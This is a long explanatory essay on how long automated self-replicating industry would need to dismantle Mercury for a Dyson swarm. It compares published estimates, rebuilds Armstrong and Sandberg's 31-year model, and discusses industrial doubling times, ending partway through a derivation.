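# How long it would take to dismantle Mercury, and what could stretch the work from years to centuries

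## The proposal to dismantle Mercury and the range of published estimates

Dismantling Mercury is a hypothetical engineering project in which automated machines would mine the entire planet, throw the material into space and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Physicists and futurists have discussed ways of taking planets apart since the 1960s, at first because an alien civilisation might have done it and astronomers might be able to see the result. The idea now also appears in forecasts of what would follow advanced AI, some of which have the work finished within years or decades. Published figures for Mercury run from eleven days to 174 years, and an older scheme for a much larger planet would take tens of thousands of years. The estimates mostly use the same assumptions about gravity and sunlight, but they differ on how fast machines could multiply, which limits to count, and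 sometimes what counts as finished.

### Swarms, replicators and doubling

A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson reasoned that a civilisation whose energy use grew by only 1 per cent a year would use about a trillion times as much after 3,000 years, far more than its planet receives from its star. He expected such a civilisation to surround its star with structures, whose waste heat astronomers could look for as infrared light. Science fiction writers turned this into a solid shell, the "Dyson sphere". Dyson had in mind a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, and called a solid shell "mechanically impossible" (quoted in Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres*).

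The most detailed published plan for building a swarm out of Mercury comes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Eternity in six hours* (2013) proposed large, very thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on a smaller number of heat engines or solar cells, which could beam the power elsewhere. Mercury suits the purpose because it is close to the Sun and is roughly 70 per cent metal and 30 per cent silicate rock. Its weak gravity and lack of an atmosphere also make launches easier.

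No workforce sent from Earth could do the job, so every modern version of the plan relies on replicators, which are machines or whole industrial systems that make working copies of themselves from local material and energy. Nobody has built one that could copy itself from bare rock, but living things do something similar. Armstrong and Sandberg give the example of an acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. On Mercury, the system would have to copy its mines, refineries, launchers and power supply.

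Copying matters because it lets the number of machines keep doubling. In a blog post, *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?*, Sandberg calculated how long construction would take without it. A present-day solar factory makes perhaps 2 million square metres of cells a year, so it would need 140 million billion years to cover a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit. A million such factories would still need 140 billion years, about ten times the age of the universe.

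If the stock of collectors doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time, one square kilometre becomes about a thousand after ten doublings and about a million after twenty. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so covering it would take about 55 doublings from one square kilometre. The source list for Kurzgesagt's *Dyson Sphere*, a popular science video, rounds this up to 60 and assumes a month for each, for a total of five years; the video's script gives a decade. Almost all of the visible work falls at the end, with half of the swarm built in the last doubling. Halfway through the 55 doublings, the collectors would cover about half the area of the Earth's surface, which is a few billionths of the final swarm.

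### The planet in numbers

All the calculations about Mercury start from a handful of quantities.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass of Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg |
| Surface area of Mercury | 7.5 × 10¹³ m² |
| Binding energy of Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J |
| Energy to lift one kilogram off the surface for good | about 9 million J |
| Sunlight at Mercury's average distance | about 9 kW per m² |
| Area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance | 4.2 × 10²² m² |
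| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W |

Mercury's binding energy is the energy needed to pull all of its matter apart against its own gravity. It averages about 5.5 million joules per kilogram, which is less than the 9 million needed to remove the first kilogram, because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks.

The time required depends heavily on the source of power. The Sun radiates 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules in about 80 minutes. The sunlight that falls on Mercury, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, would take some 340,000 years to deliver the same amount, even with perfect machinery. Panels on the ground can therefore start the project but cannot finish it in a useful time. Nearly all of the energy has to come from collectors in space, which have to be built from Mercury's material.

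### Estimates from days to millennia

Dyson thought about how to take a planet apart well before anyone proposed dismantling Mercury. In the 1960 paper, he estimated that dismantling Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. In 1966, in a volume honouring the physicist Hans Bethe, he described how to dismantle a planet by spinning it until it comes apart.

*Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) describes a scheme in which engineers would lay a net of conducting cables around the planet along its lines of latitude and run a weak current through them to create a magnetic field. A stream of orbiting generators, each with an opposing field, would then fly past on paths chosen to transfer some of their orbital momentum to the planet, making it spin a little faster each time. Once an Earth-sized planet was turning about once every 100 minutes, its equator would be moving at orbital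 speed, and spinning it any faster would peel material off into space. Mercury, which now turns once every 59 days, would have to turn about once every 85 minutes to reach that point.

Armagh Planetarium puts the time for a Jupiter-like planet at tens of thousands of years. A drawback of the method is that the planet yields no building material until matter starts to leave its equator, so the early work cannot supply material for a larger workforce later. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson credited the novelist Olaf Stapledon with the idea and said of the method, "I wasn't advocating that". His point was that physics allows it, so aliens might have done it.

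The shortest estimate for dismantling Mercury, 11 days, comes from Robert Bradbury. Armstrong and Sandberg name his unpublished analysis of planetary disassembly as their inspiration. In 1999 Bradbury and Eugene Leitl argued over whether 11 days was possible. Bradbury treated energy as the main constraint, and his calculation included enough to break every chemical bond in the planet. Leitl doubted that anything on the surface could survive the heat. Finishing in 11 days would mean removing an average of 3.5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms every second, more than thirty times the mass of Mars's moon Phobos.

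Sandberg's blog post has a similar simple model that makes the role of energy explicit. Each square metre of collector supplies *k* watts, and lifting and processing the material for another square metre takes *x* joules. The area therefore grows exponentially, and the total time is (*x*/*k*) × ln(final area / starting area). Sandberg assumed that the material came from the Earth, that collectors weighed one kilogram per square metre, and that *k* = 300 watts and *x* = 40 million joules. The ratio *x*/*k* is then 37 hours, giving a doubling time of about 26 hours. The logarithm is close to 50, so a complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun takes 78 days. Mercury's weaker gravity and stronger sunlight would shorten that. But the model leaves out the time a machine needs to turn rock into a working collector. Sandberg acknowledges this and adds that moving material into place takes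 about a year and that heating of the planet would be "major".

The same post also gives a slow case, in which construction grows by around 2 per cent a year, as economies have tended to, and the shell takes about 250 years to build. This figure looks like a slip, because 2 per cent growth corresponds to a time constant of 50 years, and multiplying that by the same logarithm of about 50 gives nearer 2,500 years. The post also gives an estimate of 378 years, based on the copying times of living things and machines, for replicators that each weigh 100 tonnes and take 5.6 years to copy themselves.

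Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, bases an estimate on how quickly a colony could double its mass, without accounting for energy. A colony of a billion kilograms has to grow by 14 powers of ten to match the mass of Mercury, which takes about 47 doublings, or close to four years at one month each. Kokotajlo explicitly set heat aside. The calculation is correct within these limits, but its result depends entirely on the assumed one-month doubling time.

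Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days. This pace depends largely on their assumption that raw material takes five years after launch to become a working collector. Two other figures in circulation, 40 and 50 years, come from earlier accounts of the same plan, so all three count as one estimate. Pomeroy (2017), in *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, took the 50-year figure from a lecture Armstrong gave in 2012.

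### The 2012 dispute

The forty-year version caused the only public dispute over the numbers that reached a wide audience. In *How to build a Dyson sphere in five (relatively) easy steps*, published on 29 March 2012, the Canadian futurist Dvorsky described Armstrong's plan as a repeating cycle: get energy, mine Mercury, move the material into orbit, make collectors and extract energy. The first array would cover one square kilometre. Each cycle would take ten years, about half the planet's mass would be usable, and four cycles would complete the work. Dvorsky thought humanity could begin in 25 to 50 years.

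Forbes writer Alex Knapp sent the proposal to the astronomer Phil Plait. Plait answered that dismantling Mercury would take 2 × 10³⁰ joules, that Dvorsky had glossed over this, and that someone should ask how long the collectors would need to recover that energy. According to Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let's Solve the Energy Crisis*, Knapp calculated that it would take 120 trillion years for the swarm at its earliest stage and 174 years for the full swarm encircling the Sun. He concluded that a civilisation able to use that much energy up front would not need a Dyson sphere. In Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*, Boyle repeated the 174-year figure and judged the project pointless.

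The 174-year figure is far too long for a swarm that encircles the Sun, which would collect the required 2 × 10³⁰ joules in about an hour and a half. Collecting that energy over 174 years takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ watts, roughly one millionth of the Sun's output.

That coincidence suggests a unit error. Dvorsky's article gives 1.7 × 10²³ kilograms of usable material and collectors of 245 grams per square metre, which makes 6.9 × 10²³ square metres, or 6.9 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres. Knapp's two times differ by a factor of 6.9 × 10¹¹. If his earliest stage was Dvorsky's single square kilometre, then his full swarm covered only 6.9 × 10¹¹ square kilometres. That is too small by a factor of a million, the number of square metres in a square kilometre. This doesn't prove that he made a unit error, but it is hard to find another calculation that gives 174.

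Correcting the number does not answer Knapp's argument that the energy has to exist before the work can begin. The project can collect its energy as it proceeds, because the first collectors power the mining of material for the next ones, and those power a larger round of mining. In under 17 minutes, sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers to one square metre the 9 million joules needed to lift one kilogram off the planet. Even if machines waste most of that energy, a collector weighing a few kilograms per square metre can produce as much energy as its own launch used within days. Its energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce the energy that it took to build, is therefore short compared with any of the construction times above. The planet's binding energy has to be supplied over the whole project, mostly near the end, when the swarm is enormous.

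Knapp heard this reply and did not accept it, according to *why we won't build a dyson sphere soon*, an early April 2012 post on the blog World of Weird Things. The post sides with Dvorsky on the bookkeeping but objects to the plan on other grounds. It argues that most of the power would be lost in beaming it to where people could use it, and that the first robots and mines would cost tens of trillions of dollars, with no one nearby to repair them. The beaming objection applies to sending power to Earth. Dismantling Mercury only requires beaming power to Mercury, and Armstrong's efficiency of one third is meant to cover that loss. The repair objection is stronger, because a seed factory that breaks down before it can copy itself never doubles.

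Felton (2024), in *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm*, still cites the 174-year figure, but as the time that dismantling would take if people went about it slowly. This is the third meaning given to the number, which was probably wrong under the first. It belongs in a table of published estimates because readers will come across it, but it should not be treated as evidence that the work would take centuries.

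| Time | Whose figure | End point | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | Bradbury, disputed by Leitl | Mercury gone | Energy supply |
| 78 days | Sandberg, basic model | Complete shell at the Earth's distance, made from the Earth | Energy supply; doubling in about 26 hours |
| About 4 years | Kokotajlo | Machinery equal to Mercury's mass | Assumed doubling time of one month |
| 5 to 10 years | Kurzgesagt | Swarm around the Sun | Assumed month per doubling |
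| 31 years | Armstrong and Sandberg | Mercury gone, half of it made into collectors | Five-year processing delay |
| 40 years | Dvorsky, after Armstrong | Mercury gone, half of it made into collectors | Ten-year rounds |
| 174 years | Knapp and Plait | None: a payback time | Probable error in units |
| Up to 378 years | Sandberg, heavy replicators | Very light shell at the Earth's distance | 5.6 years per copy |
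| Tens of thousands of years | Dyson's scheme, per Armagh Planetarium | A Jupiter-like planet spun apart | Slow spin-up |

### Three finishing lines

The end points in the table differ more than they seem to. Removing the whole planet means lifting 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Capturing all of the Sun's light requires 4.2 × 10²² square metres of collectors at Mercury's distance, and their total mass depends on their mass per square metre (areal density).

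Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that half of Mercury, spread over a sphere around the Sun, would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is the material available, and a mirror may need much less. They call the thickness "ample" and think a film of about 0.001 millimetres, held up by struts, is likelier. Iron film that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre, so a complete swarm would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of the planet's mass, not counting the struts and engines. Miners could get that by stripping roughly the top kilometre and a half of Mercury's surface, if all of the rock were usable.

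Other estimates of the density differ by a factor of more than 50,000. Dvorsky reports a suggestion by Sandberg of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun with about 42 kilograms per square metre, which would use up several planets. Sandberg's later post cites a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that at 0.78 grams per square metre the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity, so a collector could stay in place without orbiting. This range explains why Dvorsky writes that enclosing the Sun requires dismantling Venus and some of the outer planets too, while Armstrong and Sandberg say Mercury provides more than enough material.

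Capturing one per cent of sunlight is a much nearer goal. With the same thin film, it takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of material, equivalent to a layer of Mercury's surface some 15 metres deep, and yields 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts before losses. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* gives the world's power consumption in 2019 as 18.35 terawatts, about 200 billion times less. The paper also shows how loosely people use the term "swarm". It applies the word to 5.5 billion satellites around Mars that would match 2019 consumption, one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, within fifty years of the start of construction.

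While growth by doubling continues, the choice of endpoint has little effect on the total time. Going from capturing one per cent of sunlight to capturing all of it takes fewer than seven further doublings, or about seven months at Kokotajlo's pace. But if the mass that can leave the planet each year is capped, the time rises in proportion to the mass removed. Removing all of Mercury then takes a thousand times as long as lifting the material for a complete thin-film swarm, and a hundred thousand times as long as lifting enough to catch one per cent of the light.

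## Rebuilding the 31-year calculation

The 31-year figure comes from about two pages of the March 2013 preprint of *Eternity in six hours*. Those pages contain five assumptions, a result and two graphs, but no equation. The assumptions are specific enough to rebuild the model, and doing so shows why the answer depends mostly on the five-year processing delay. The published total is also about four years shorter than the stated assumptions imply.

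### Five assumptions

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

1. Collectors deliver one third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy at Mercury, after losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. One tenth of the energy goes into throwing material off the planet, for example with mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers). The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is lost.
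4. It takes five years to process launched material into collectors and place them in the right orbit.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Under these assumptions, they find that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. An earlier mailing-list post, *SPACE* (Bradbury 1999), described the basic loop, in which a growing array of collectors would beam power down to mass drivers all over the planet.

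Some of the assumptions are better supported than others. Sandberg said in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser 2014) that he and Armstrong had considered a "steampunk" collector design, in which iron mirrors focus sunlight on boilers that drive turbines. They wanted to check that large-scale power was possible even if Mercury lacked the elements for solar cells. The one-tenth share for launching also looks reasonable. Lifting a kilogram takes 9 million joules, so the assumption leaves 81 million for mining and processing it. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy of chemical bonds at less than a million joules per mole, or at most 18 million joules per kilogram for iron.

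The five years have much less support. The preprint compares them only with Mercury's orbital period of 88 days. That suggests there is enough time to move things around the Sun, but it doesn't show how long an orbiting factory would need to turn rock into mirrors and engines.

The preprint also acknowledges that all five numbers are averages, because conditions change as the work proceeds. Placing collectors is trivial at first and harder once many others are in orbit. The surface has less iron than the core, so the early work wastes more material, and the first collectors may have to use less iron. Near the end, little gravity is left to overcome, so chemical processing takes a larger share of the energy. The core's heat is a cooling problem, or possibly a source of power.

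### From one kilogram to a growth rate

Sunlight at Mercury's average distance carries about 9.1 kilowatts per square metre. A collector delivers a third of that, or about 3 kilowatts, so the first square kilometre supplies 3 billion watts. Each launched kilogram takes 90 million joules, 9 million for the lift and 81 million for everything else, so the first array can power the launch of about 34 kilograms a second.

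Half of each kilogram becomes collector. At the plan's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, half a kilogram makes 0.128 square metres of collector, which delivers about 387 watts. It recovers the 90 million joules in 2.7 days, which is the energy payback time of the whole system.

If new collectors started work the moment their material left the ground, each square metre of collector would supply the energy for 136 more every year. The swarm would double about every two days, and Mercury would be gone in 103 days. (Sandberg's *What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives a strict lower bound on the order of days for a rocky planet, if the builder already has more than enough collectors.) The five-year processing delay stretches the 103 days to decades.

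Let A(t) be the collector area at time t, τ the processing delay and g the 136 square metres that each square metre pays for in a year. The collectors that enter service today come from material launched τ years ago, and the amount launched then depended on the area at that time. So

dA/dt = g · A(t − τ), with g = 136 per year and τ = 5 years.

For the first five years, the array launches material at a constant rate and its area stays at one square kilometre, because no new collectors have arrived yet. Once they start arriving, the area grows by 136 square kilometres a year, reaching 681 in year 10. The new collectors also launch material from the time they enter service, so the area reaches about 230,000 square kilometres in year 15 and 53 million in year 20. Armstrong and Sandberg describe this pattern, in which power at first rises in five-year cycles and then settles into steady exponential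 growth.

The steady rate comes from trying a solution of the form A = e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. Putting that into the equation gives

λ · e^(λτ) = g.

With τ = 5 and g = 136, λ is 0.985 per year, so the doubling time, ln 2 / λ, is a little over eight months.

### Why five years is not the doubling time

A full swarm needs 55 doublings, which would take 275 years at five years each, so the five years can't be the swarm's doubling time in a 31-year calculation. Readers often take it that way, and popular retellings make the mistake easy. The video script by Rational Animations, for example, has the available power increasing exponentially "every 5 year cycle".

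A swarm can double in less time than its five-year processing delay because each collector keeps launching material while its first batch is in the factory. Every 2.7 days, a collector launches enough material to build another of the same size. By the time the first batch comes back, it has launched enough for about 680 times its own area. Once the growth rate is steady, the swarm multiplies by about 138 every five years, which is just over seven doublings.

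The delay also means that Mercury disappears years before the swarm is complete. In the equation, half of the planet's mass leaves in the last eight months and 98 per cent in the last four years, which agrees with the published account. When the last of this material leaves, nearly all of it is still being processed, and less than 1 per cent of the final swarm is working. On the published schedule, Mercury is gone by year 31, but the last collectors start work in year 36.

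The power available at the end is correspondingly small, about 10²⁴ watts, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the Sun's output. A commenter on the Rational Animations script reads roughly the same value from the published graph. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that checks the plan, is therefore wrong that a significant fraction of the Sun's output would go to Mercury near the end. Its main objection still holds, because 10²⁴ watts is enormous for one planet and the model sets no limit on the heat.

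### The missing four years

With the stated inputs, the equation gives 35.6 years for the removal of Mercury. The published figure is 31.2.

Mercury's weakening gravity does not account for the 31-year figure. Later kilograms take less energy to lift, but most of the mass leaves so late that the energy saved has little time to compound, and the project is only about six months shorter. Using the average of 5.5 million joules per kilogram from the first day would bring the total down to about 33 years, which is still too long, and would be wrong because the early kilograms take the full 9 million joules.

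The starting condition is a better candidate. Solving an equation with a delay requires an assumption about what happened before time zero, and the simplest is that the area had always been one square kilometre. The first array has then already been launching material for five years when the clock starts, so new collectors arrive from the first day, every later event happens five years earlier, and Mercury disappears after 30.6 years. A launch energy about 10 per cent higher than 90 million joules per kilogram would account for the remaining seven months or so.

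The published graph gives this explanation some support. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* marks a power of 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts on it and finds that the project reaches that power in a decade. (The post gives this figure as the sunlight falling on Mercury, which is really about 26 times greater, but the error doesn't change when the curve reaches the marked power.) In the equation, reaching that power takes nearly 17 years starting from nothing, but under 12 with five years of launched material already on the way. The published curve therefore seems to be several years ahead from early on, as it would be if the first delay were missing. Weaker gravity would change the curve only at the end. This is a rough reading of one chart, and only the original code could settle it.

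The gap hardly matters when the question is whether the work would take decades or centuries, but it means that the figure of 31 years and 85 days does not follow precisely from the five assumptions.

### Which version contains the calculation

It is also uncertain whether the calculation appears in the peer-reviewed paper. Readers who compared the versions have reported online that the article in *Acta Astronautica* cuts the preprint's eight-page section on the launch phase, which includes the disassembly of Mercury, to one paragraph.

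The text certainly changed between versions. Muehlhauser quotes a summary of the paper that does not appear in the preprint, and a passage on the robustness of the results that ends with three words about shielding that the preprint lacks. The summary still lists "constructing Dyson spheres" among the tasks that the paper shows to be feasible. But Oxford's catalogue entry for Armstrong and Sandberg has an abstract that opens almost exactly like the preprint's. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, cites the journal article and a later paper when calculating how much of Mercury would make a foil half a millimetre thick. That thickness comes from the section that the journal supposedly cut.

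This evidence is too indirect to confirm or reject the report. The preprint is the safe source to cite for the 31-year figure, and the paper's publication in a journal is not good evidence that referees checked the number.

The paper's argument did not depend on a precise figure. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could start colonising other galaxies quickly by cosmic standards, which makes the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. A figure of 3,000 years would support that argument as well as 31. Later writers have used the 31-year estimate more confidently. Harry writes, based on the feedback loop alone, that such a swarm could be built "in a matter of decades".

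### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how changing one input affects the completion time when the others stay as stated. Every case starts with no material in transit.

| Input changed | Growth rate λ, per year | Doubling time | Mercury gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 8 months | 36 years |
| Processing delay of 1 month | 22 | 12 days | 20 months |
| Processing delay of 1 year | 3.6 | 10 weeks | 10 years |
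| Processing delay of 10 years | 0.55 | 15 months | 63 years |
| Processing delay of 20 years | 0.31 | 27 months | 112 years |
| Collectors deliver a tenth as much energy | 0.62 | 13 months | 59 years |
| All energy goes into launching | 1.4 | 6 months | 24 years |
| A quarter of the planet is usable | 0.87 | 10 months | 40 years |
| First array of 1,000 m² | 0.99 | 8 months | 43 years |
| First array of 1 million km² | 0.99 | 8 months | 22 years |

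Cutting efficiency tenfold slows growth by a factor of only 1.6 and adds 23 years. Lengthening the delay tenfold, from one year to ten, adds 53 years and makes the project more than six times as long.

The reason is visible in the equation for λ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

λτ + ln λ = ln g.

Efficiency, launch energy and the usable share of the planet all enter through g, which appears only inside a logarithm. A collector with a tenth of the output launches enough material during the delay for 68 copies of itself instead of 680, which is about six doublings instead of a little over nine. The delay τ multiplies the growth rate λ directly. For delays between one and twenty years, λτ stays between 3.6 and 6.1, so the growth rate is roughly five divided by the delay.

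Armstrong and Sandberg are right that the efficiency of solar capture does not change their model's results much, but wrong to explain that disassembly time scales linearly with the available energy. If it did, a tenfold loss of efficiency would turn 31 years into more than 300. Linear scaling does hold for the later stage of their plan, in which a finished swarm of fixed size powers the launch of probes to other galaxies.

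They also argue that the details are unimportant, because exponential growth will complete the swarm in a few rounds of mining, processing and placing. The number of rounds is indeed small and fairly stable. Removing Mercury takes ten rounds if each lasts a year, about seven if each lasts five years and between five and six if each lasts twenty. But a round could plausibly last anything from weeks to decades, and the completion time depends on its length.

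If processing took six months instead of five years, the equation gives a total of six years for the whole project. Some forecasts assume that the total shrinks in proportion to the processing time, which would give about three years. It shrinks less than that because, with a shorter delay, a collector has less time to launch copies of itself before the first ones return, so the energy payback time matters more.

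*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the plan spends many years in space building up to a level of power that panels on Mercury's surface could supply. Starting with a million square kilometres of panels on the ground would save 14 years and cover a little over 1 per cent of the planet. Someone would still have to build them, but they wouldn't need to be launched or put into orbit, and their processing delay could be much shorter than five years.

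### Counting doublings instead

The equation treats energy as the only limit on growth once the delay has passed. In year 6, the collector area rises from 1 square kilometre to 137. For the next round to follow on schedule, the number of mines, mass drivers and processing plants must also grow 137-fold that year. Over the whole project, the launch rate rises from 34 kilograms a second to about 10¹⁶, which requires about 48 doublings of the launch equipment. The model includes the energy for this work in its nine-tenths share, but it allows no time for building the machines.

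Counting doublings avoids that assumption. The total time is the doubling time of the whole industry, whatever sets it, multiplied by the 55 doublings.

| Doubling time of the whole industry | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 years |
| 8 months | 37 years |
| 1 year | 55 years |
| 2 years | 110 years |
| 5 years | 275 years |

A seed a thousand times larger saves only ten doublings. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) begins its last stage with a colony of a trillion tons and gives 30 to 33 more doublings for the colony to become a Dyson sphere. Reaching the paper's own minimum mass for the sphere, 10¹⁹ tons, would take only about 23 doublings, while 30 would produce about three times the mass of Mercury. At two years each, even 23 doublings take 46 years.

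Harry uses the same method for a different project, a carbon tether of 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms for a giant sunshade. The tether would come from the dwarf planet Ceres, where machines that initially make a tonne a year would double their capacity annually. Harry allows 50 years. The arithmetic is right to within a couple of years, but the result is the number of doublings multiplied by an assumed doubling time of one year.

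Estimates of this type also differ in what the assumed month or year refers to. Kurzgesagt assumes that building collectors takes a month. If that month is a processing delay and energy is the only limit, the delay equation gives 20 months to dismantle Mercury, but if it is the doubling time of all the machinery, the work takes nearly five years. A factory that makes one collector in a month might take far longer to produce a second factory, and then neither figure applies.

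So the useful question is how quickly a complete industry could copy itself. In 2014 Sandberg gave Muehlhauser a list of the analyses that would most help in judging how likely such a civilisation is to colonise the galaxy and beyond. "Firmer numbers of seed sizes and replication times" had the lowest of the list's three priority ratings. That ranking makes sense for journeys lasting millions of years, but dismantling Mercury would take 37 years with a doubling time of eight months and 110 years with a doubling time of two years.

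## Estimating the doubling time of a self-copying industry

Most estimates for Mercury either assume a doubling time or derive it from a single guess, such as the five-year processing delay. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates one from industrial data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays. Binder estimates that the Earth's economy could double roughly once a year if robots and computers did all the work and industry reinvested all its output. The doubling time depends on how long a complete set of mines, mills and factories needs to build a second set, and the same is true on Mercury.

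### Payback times as speed limits

The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder uses both sets of tables to work out a payback time for every industry, which is how long its plant must run to produce as much of its own product as went into building that plant. For a power station, this is the energy payback time. For the steel industry, it is the time needed to make as much steel as the mills contain and suppliers used up in building the mills.

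A sector with a payback time of P years can grow at a rate of at most 1/P a year, so it needs at least 0.69 × P years to double (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). An economy cannot for long grow faster than a sector it depends on, so each sector's payback time limits the growth of the whole economy. The figures below assume robot labour and factories working round the clock, and they leave out construction delays.

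| Sector | Payback time today | Payback time with solar power instead of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Doubling time of the whole economy* | *7 months* | *17 months* |

Energy supply is the slowest sector in both columns. In the first column, the whole economy grows far more slowly than any sector's cap would allow, because each cap includes only what a sector needs of its own product and ignores what it needs from other sectors. For example, an economy might consist of power stations and machine shops, where replacing either takes one month of its own output and five months of the other's. Each sector has a payback time of one month if only its own product is counted, but the two together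 have a payback time of six months.

Energy has a limited effect on growth in the fossil-fuelled economy, where making it completely free would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. In the solar economy, energy largely determines the doubling time. Today's panels rule out doubling in less than 13 months, and the economy as a whole takes 17.

### What American methods could do

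Binder's main result assumes that industry keeps its 2017 production methods and replaces only its workers. With free labour and plants that stop only for maintenance, the economy grows at a rate of 0.85 a year and doubles in 10 months. Paying for the robots and computers lowers the rate to 0.79, and allowing for poorer ores and costlier energy lowers it to 0.70. Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Plants that never stopped would shorten that to nine months.

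These are maximum rates, which assume that nothing is consumed. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the methods change, but only to ones that industry uses now or used in the past. Factories without people need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Machines can be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the stock for most of its life. Some old methods also become attractive again when labour costs almost nothing. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

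Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gets a similar result by cruder methods. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to that capital. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut that to a year or less. It also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. The simplest calculation gives five months, and corrections in both directions bring it to about a year. The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence because Binder helped to suggest the approach behind the manufacturing estimate.

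All these results rest on measurements of what real machines produce, but they assume full automation, and no industry has yet run without people from the mine to the finished machine. Analyzing broad sectors could also hide problems in making complicated goods. Commenting under the name djbinder, Binder doubts that computer chips would be a bottleneck but says he has not investigated it in detail. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that the analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

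Mercury has no oil or coal, and no air to burn them in, so the electrified economy is the closer model. Excluding construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of 18 months with solar panels and batteries at the costs projected for 2030, and 17 months with nuclear power.

### A power system that repays itself in days

Today's solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder also designed a system that would last only one year and use as little material as possible. Its panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs sunlight well enough to work at half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

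Making a square metre of this film takes about 4 million joules. At a sunny site on Earth, it would deliver an average of 40 watts, counting nights and losses, so it would generate that much energy in 28 hours. Including cables and voltage converters lengthens this time.

| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, daylight only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
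| Power used on the spot, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daylight only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The doubling times are longer than the payback times because the payback times in the table leave out the energy needed to build the factories and the delay between spending energy and getting any back. Both matter only when growth is fast. If energy payback were the only limit, each doubling time would be 0.69 times the payback time.

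### Why doubling takes longer than payback

Aluminium smelting accounts for 3 of the 10.4 days of payback in the 1,000-kilometre design with batteries. A smelting cell, or pot, passes a current through molten salts to separate aluminium from its oxide. Binder's pot weighs about 200 tonnes, takes 2.6 trillion joules to build and lasts a year, in which it makes 810 tonnes of metal. At 76 million joules per kilogram, producing that metal takes 62 trillion joules. The pot therefore uses as much energy in 15.5 days of running as it took to build.

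In an economy that hardly grows, building the pot adds little to the energy needed to make aluminium. Spread over a year of production, it adds about 3 million joules per kilogram, or 4 per cent.

Suppose the economy doubles every 13 days, growing about 5.4 per cent a day. For every 100 pots in service, it has to build 5.4 more each day. Building those takes 14 trillion joules a day, and producing metal in the existing 100 takes 17 trillion. Each kilogram of aluminium then takes about 139 million joules instead of 76 million. The average pot is only 19 days old, so the energy used to build it is spread over little metal.

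Every process in the design carries a surcharge of this kind, and it rises with the growth rate. Adding them up gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154λ days, where λ is the growth rate per day. The growth rate can be at most one divided by the payback time, so at the limit

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1.

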